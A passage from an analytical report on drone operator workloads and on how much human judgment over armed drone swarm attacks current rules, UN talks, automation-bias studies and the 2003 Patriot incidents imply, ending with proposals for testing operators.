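The value of a waiver depends on how often flights overlap. If a police force has drones at four sites and each is needed in the air a tenth of the time, two or more are needed together about 5% of the time, as with the four Predators. The rest of the time, one pilot can lawfully do all the work. Without a waiver, the force must either keep a second pilot on duty for that 5% or let some calls wait. On the figures used earlier, covering one seat around the clock takes at least seven pilots, so the waiver could save the force seven salaries.

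Replacing a drone that has a low battery also puts two aircraft in the air for a few minutes. A force that keeps a drone over an incident for hours will need the waiver several times an hour, although its pilot may never feel busy.

A regulator's limit of 1:4 allows one pilot to fly up to four drones, but it doesn't show that a particular pilot can manage four emergencies at once. A police force could reasonably allow one pilot four routine flights but require a second pilot as soon as two of them involve people in danger. The ratio also excludes mechanics and the officers who act on what the camera shows, who are needed at any ratio.

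### What runs out first

A unit flying small drones usually runs short of charged batteries and people to handle the drones before its operator is fully occupied. Gosselin-Malo puts the typical flight time of the small drones used in swarms at about 30 minutes. The table assumes that a battery takes an hour to charge and that someone needs six minutes to recover a drone, change its battery, check it and relaunch it. It also includes the operator's time for judging doubtful pictures, at half a minute each, as in the rescuer's case.

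| | 4 drones in the air | 10 drones | 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches per hour | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| People needed to turn drones around | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Batteries in use or charging | 12 | 30 | 120 |
| Operator's time, one picture per drone every 20 minutes | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Operator's time, one picture per drone every 200 minutes | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |

With ten drones, the two people changing batteries on the ground are fully occupied, while the operator is free three quarters of the time, even with the poorer detection software. Adding ten more drones would require two more people on the ground but no more operators. With forty drones and the poorer software, the operator's time also becomes a limit. Better detection software frees some of her time but doesn't reduce the work of the eight people changing batteries.

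Docking stations that recharge drones automatically can remove most of the handling, which is one reason delivery firms and police forces operate more drones per person than soldiers do. The stations take up space and need power, so they suit rooftops better than trenches. One-way attack drones need no recovery or recharging, but each flight uses up an aircraft, so the unit is limited by how many it can carry and replace.

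A unit can predict a battery shortage, but jamming or a hill can cut off radio contact with half its drones in a second. Each added video feed also uses bandwidth, so a unit may have enough drones, batteries and operators to watch ten places but only enough bandwidth for four. Software on the drones that sends single pictures instead of continuous video reduces both bandwidth use and the operator's workload.

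Larger aircraft such as the Reaper fly for many hours and need few launches, so trained crews are the scarce resource. Operators' attention also becomes scarce when the vehicles carry weapons and a person has to approve each attack, because better batteries do not shorten the time each decision takes.

A commander can tell what currently limits the unit by looking at what is waiting. If charged drones sit on the ground, the unit needs more people to launch them. If the launch crew is idle beside empty chargers, the unit needs more batteries or power. If drones circle with unanswered requests, the unit needs another operator, fewer vehicles or software that requests input less often.

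## Checking whether one person can still judge each attack

An operator can keep ten armed drones busy without having time to judge what they attack. Governments and the Red Cross have tried to define how much judgment people must exercise over an attack, and their standards differ enough that a unit could meet one and fail another.

### What the rules ask for

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. It requires designers of such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats have argued at the UN that no single level suits every weapon and situation. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action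 by an operator, even if the operator can still override it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, though operator-supervised ones that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attack are exempt.

Sari (2026), a legal paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive. The Pentagon has reorganised its unmanned programmes since then, so there may be a newer version. Because the directive names commanders as well as operators, a weapon can comply even if the only person who judged the attack was a commander who set the mission an hour earlier. The directive gives no basis for deriving an operator-to-vehicle ratio.

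The laws of war apply to every weapon. They require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants additional, specific limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on those whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit, and asks for another on those that a person's presence can trigger. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren when the weapon arrives, but a tank remains a military object. These proposals would not require a person to approve each attack on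 a tank.

States have debated the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Aurel Sari and published on the blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the agreed description, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by an operator. Sari's objection, which applies to many swarms, is that the vehicles in a network that find, confirm and strike a target may change with the circumstances, so nobody can always say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

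According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, if they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. The distinction matters even more to a swarm's operator, since approving an attack on the six trucks she is watching differs from approving attacks on trucks in general.

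The agreed text also calls for control and human judgment, but states disagree about what that involves. Türkiye said it does not require constant direct control, and a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a person authorised earlier. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and Austria complains that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared. That summer's draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair's summary of the final version mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets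 how much progress the final text leaves out but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. In the same article, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee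 a month before. A commander setting a ratio in 2027 will therefore have to rely on the existing law of war and national policy, without an international rule on how many attacks one person may judge.

### Ten seconds for each attack

Suppose an operator's armed drones are watching a road when a column appears, and within four minutes they find 24 vehicles they could attack. She has 240 seconds, or 10 per vehicle. If she keeps to 70% utilisation, she has 168 seconds, or 7 per vehicle.

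A careful review might take 30 seconds, because she has to study the picture, check the software's label against it, look for people nearby and remember where friendly troops are. At that pace she can examine eight vehicles in the four minutes, or five if she keeps to 70%. The averages also make her task look easier than it is, because vehicles don't appear at regular intervals. If half of them appear in the first minute, she has 3.5 seconds for each of those.

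The fate of the vehicles the operator doesn't examine depends on whether the drones need her consent to attack or attack unless she objects. Suppose three of the 24 vehicles in a column are not lawful targets, perhaps an ambulance and two farm trucks. Assume also that a 30-second review catches nine wrong proposals in ten, a 7-second look catches half, and she never refuses a valid one. The table gives averages over many such columns.

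| What she does with her 168 seconds | Valid attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews five carefully; the drones leave the others alone | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| Reviews five carefully; the drones attack the others | 21 | 2.4 |
| Looks at all 24 for 7 seconds each | 21 | 1.5 |
| Approves everything unseen | 21 | 3 |

A unit that counts only destroyed military vehicles would see no difference between the last three rows. In each row, the log would record that a person had approved every attack or had the chance to object.

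These catch rates are invented, and a unit needs to measure them more than any other figures here. If practised operators caught nine in ten wrong proposals in a 7-second glance, the third row would fall to 0.3 wrong attacks, and one person could reasonably judge the whole column.

### Approving a group, an area or a rule

She can save time by making one decision cover several attacks. Suppose the 24 vehicles travel in four formations of six. She spends 30 seconds establishing what a formation is and who is near it, then 2 seconds on each vehicle to look for one that doesn't belong. Each formation takes 42 seconds, so all four take exactly 168. This works because she only has to identify the formation and check who is near it once for all six vehicles, but it leaves her 2 seconds to spot an ambulance that has joined the convoy.

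The operator can instead decide in advance that the drones may attack any vehicle on a certain stretch of road. She may spend ten minutes on this decision, with a legal adviser beside her and no one waiting on her. But her information then starts to go out of date. If an average of two civilian vehicles an hour use the road, the chance that at least one arrives is about 12% within four minutes and 86% within an hour. A short time limit on the permission therefore protects those drivers better than a longer briefing would.

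A rule covers still more attacks. Suppose the operator lets the drones attack tanks anywhere in a district, and their software recognises 95% of tanks but mistakes one in 100 other vehicles for a tank. With 20 tanks and 400 other vehicles in the district, the drones attack 19 tanks and four other vehicles. If all but two of the tanks then withdraw, the drones attack about two tanks and four other vehicles under the same rule and with the same software, so two thirds of the attacks are now wrong. Whoever approves a rule therefore has to know what else is in the district, and to withdraw the rule when the mix of vehicles changes.

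When the operator approves an area or a rule, she has to predict what the drones will find instead of recognising a target. According to Anews, she may not know precisely what they will strike, or when and where. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, treated limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements as measures of human control. These limits reduce how much she has to predict.

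### Whether people refuse a wrong target

Experiments on target decisions give some reason to doubt the generous catch rates in the table. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), people briefly saw a series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or an ally. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and they could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, people switched to its view well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

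People in the experiment saw each picture for less than a second, so they had little more than a faint memory to rely on, and it was reasonable to defer to a machine they believed was better. An operator with a clear picture and 30 seconds to study it might keep to her own judgment, but with a poor picture and 7 seconds, her situation is closer to theirs.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to say whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after getting advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave an operator more likely to over-rely on AI than no course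 would.

Neither experiment made people supervise a fleet at the same time, but Dunlap's study of combat drones did, and found a similar weakness.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Real operators made the same kind of error in the invasion of Iraq, though their share of the blame is disputed. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were much too broad for the threat from Iraq, and the aircraft's descent met them. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given its crew a better picture of the airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

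On this account, the crew made the decision themselves, whereas the usual description of Patriot under management by exception suggests they missed the deadline for a veto. They had one target to consider and about twice the time the table allows for a careful review. But they lacked independent information to check the label against, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

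A Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The display showed an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to readiness. Nobody meant this as an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had given the order without understanding what the system would do in response.

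Analysts explained these cases differently. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, emphasized that about 41,000 coalition flights had shared the sky with nine missile attacks. If a system mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would raise about two false alarms for nine real ones. The board thought the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which never came, and wanted operators more involved. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army, blamed training that drilled routines instead of building expertise, and unquestioning trust in the automation (*Patriot Wars*, 2017).

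If Hawley is right, a consent button would change little until operators learned when to doubt the system. Two shootings are too few to show whether that is true, but they do show that an operator can have a minute to consider one target and still fail to judge it properly, so plans that allow only 7 seconds are worrying.

### Where the judgment should fall

People who want a human to approve every attack can argue that an attack's legality can depend on the facts at that moment, such as whether the soldiers beside a truck have surrendered or a family has stopped behind it. A person who sees this can refuse for a reason that nobody thought to write into a rule, and afterwards one identifiable person is responsible for the decision. The obvious objection is that an operator given 24 proposals in four minutes will properly examine only five. Supporters can accept this and conclude that an army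 unable to judge 24 attacks in four minutes should make fewer.

An operator who approves attacks one at a time can miss their combined risk, even with more time for each decision. If each of the 24 attacks has a one-in-ten chance of killing a bystander, each may look acceptable, but together they would kill two or three bystanders on average. Someone who plans the whole operation is better placed to see that total.

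This favours exercising judgment when the mission is set, with limits on area, time and target type. Artillery commanders already work this way and do not approve each shell individually. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, focuses on which tasks people hand over to a swarm and lists the difficulty of predicting its collective behaviour as an obstacle to controlling it. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines control through commands to the group and through the way its members coordinate, because nobody can direct every robot in a large swarm.

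The limits protect people only if the swarm keeps to them. A drone that navigates without satellites may be 300 metres from where its software places it, so it could strike a village 200 metres outside the approved area. If the swarm splits, the part that loses contact will not receive any change in the commander's orders. Planners can leave a margin around the area to cover position errors, but they have to base its size on tests.

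Others argue that slow approval defeats the purpose of a swarm. If the operator examines five vehicles and the drones leave the rest alone, 19 drive on toward her own side's troops, and some of those troops may die because she was careful. The argument is strongest in defence against missiles and drones, where not firing can also lead to deaths and the targets carry no people. Directive 3000.09 makes its exception for much the same situation. Russia also says that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, though its delegate offered no evidence.

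But the hurry often comes from how the unit uses its drones. Reviewing all 24 vehicles takes 12 minutes, or about 17 if the operator is busy only 70% of the time. Drones that can circle for 25 minutes, as in the earlier calculation for the Pasika system, could wait for every answer if the vehicles stayed put. Speed justifies skipping the review only when the targets will escape or do harm before she reaches them. In a separate paper, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre warns that speed also adds risk, because a fast system with a fault can repeat its mistake many times before anyone regains control.

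The choice therefore depends on the target as well as the number of drones. Advance approval is easiest to justify when the targets are tanks or radars, the approval lasts a short time, and the attacks are away from civilians. If a target might be a bus or a person, there are strong reasons for the operator to look at each one, and the number of attacks should be limited to what the operator can check.

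### What each safeguard achieves

**Caps on attacks.** If the software allows no more than five attacks in any four minutes, the operator has time to review every one. Even if she stopped reviewing, the average number of wrong attacks would fall from 3 to 0.6. However, the drones would miss up to 16 valid attacks, because they would have to let most of the column pass. A cap on simultaneous attacks has to account for how long each attack takes. If an attack takes 40 seconds from go-ahead to impact, a cap of one still allows six in four minutes, about what she can review, but a cap of two allows twelve. The cap also has to apply per operator, because a per-swarm cap would allow twice as many attacks when she takes on a second swarm.

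Under a default of **no attack without an answer**, wrong attacks in the table fall from 2.4 to 0.06 with the same five careful reviews. Waiting for an answer does little harm when the targets are stationary, but a great deal when they are missiles. The default also tempts a hurried operator to approve attacks without looking, which puts her in the table's last row even though the rules look as strict as before. The log can show this if it records how long she spent on each approval.

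The unit needs five reviewers, because the 24 reviews take 720 seconds and each person can supply 168 seconds of review time. Even five would fall behind if twelve vehicles appeared in the first minute, because twelve reviews take 360 seconds and five people have at most 300 seconds between them. There is usually nothing to review, so it makes sense for several units to share a pool of reviewers, provided that the radio links hold and the reviewers know the local situation.

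A unit can also have two people check the same attack. If each misses one wrong proposal in ten, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 100. But they usually see the same blurred picture and software label. If half of each person's errors would fool anybody, the pair misses about one in 19. A reviewer is more useful if they see the picture without the label.

Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do, and her order takes 5 seconds to arrive. If 40 seconds pass between go-ahead and impact, she has time to recall an attack if she is watching it. But when attacks start every 10 seconds, four are under way at any moment.

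Recall is less effective against a fault that affects every drone. If the software labels all farm trucks as military and the operator needs a minute to see the pattern, three trucks will have been hit by the time her order arrives. A single order to the whole group can save the others. If jamming cuts the radio link, she can't save any of them. The drones in the American live-fire test in early 2026 would have kept trying to complete their task after losing contact. Designers could make drones break off instead, but armed forces resist that default because an enemy could then stop an attack just by jamming it. An intermediate design lets a drone that has lost contact continue only against a target that a person has already examined.

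### Testing judgment

A test that measures only workload can't show whether the operator would refuse a wrong attack, because an operator who approves everything without looking has a low workload. The tester has to include proposals the operator should refuse, without telling her which they are. A simple score is the share of wrong proposals she refuses minus the share of valid ones she refuses. An operator who refuses 90% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the valid ones scores 0.8. One who approves everything or refuses everything scores 0.

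As with the Wing pilots' weather changes, the operator must refuse at least 29 wrong proposals without missing any to show that she misses fewer than one in ten. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the test takes 580 proposals, or nearly five hours at 30 seconds each. Making half of them wrong would shorten the test, but an operator who sees errors that often will stay suspicious and score higher than she would in real service.

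Several other measurements would help:

- **The effect of the label.** Operators judge the same pictures, half of them with a correct label from the software and half with a wrong one. The difference between the two groups shows how much of the decision is the software's.
- **The effect of time.** The tester allows 7, 15 and 30 seconds per proposal. This replaces the invented catch rates with real ones and shows the fastest pace at which the operator still adds anything.
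- **What she looked at.** An eye tracker shows whether she looked for people near the target or only at the label. Afterwards, the tester can ask what would have made her refuse.
- **What a refusal leads to.** The tester checks that the attack actually stops, and also how her superiors respond. An operator who has to explain every refusal but no approval will learn to approve.

A unit that approves areas or rules in advance has to test how well the commander can predict the swarm's strikes. Before each run, the commander writes down how many targets the swarm will strike, what kind they will be, where they will be, and what it might strike by mistake. The testers compare this forecast with what happens, then change something the commander doesn't control, such as the amount of civilian traffic, and repeat the run. If the forecasts are often wrong, the commander can't anticipate the weapon's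 effects, and the ICRC says such weapons should be prohibited.

The objects in the test also have to be ambiguous. In the DARPA exercise, printed codes stood in for enemies and civilians, and the software read the codes to identify each object, so a commander had no reason to doubt the identification. A test of judgment needs military and civilian trucks of the same model, decoys, and volunteers who come out of a building with their hands up after the drones have started their attack.
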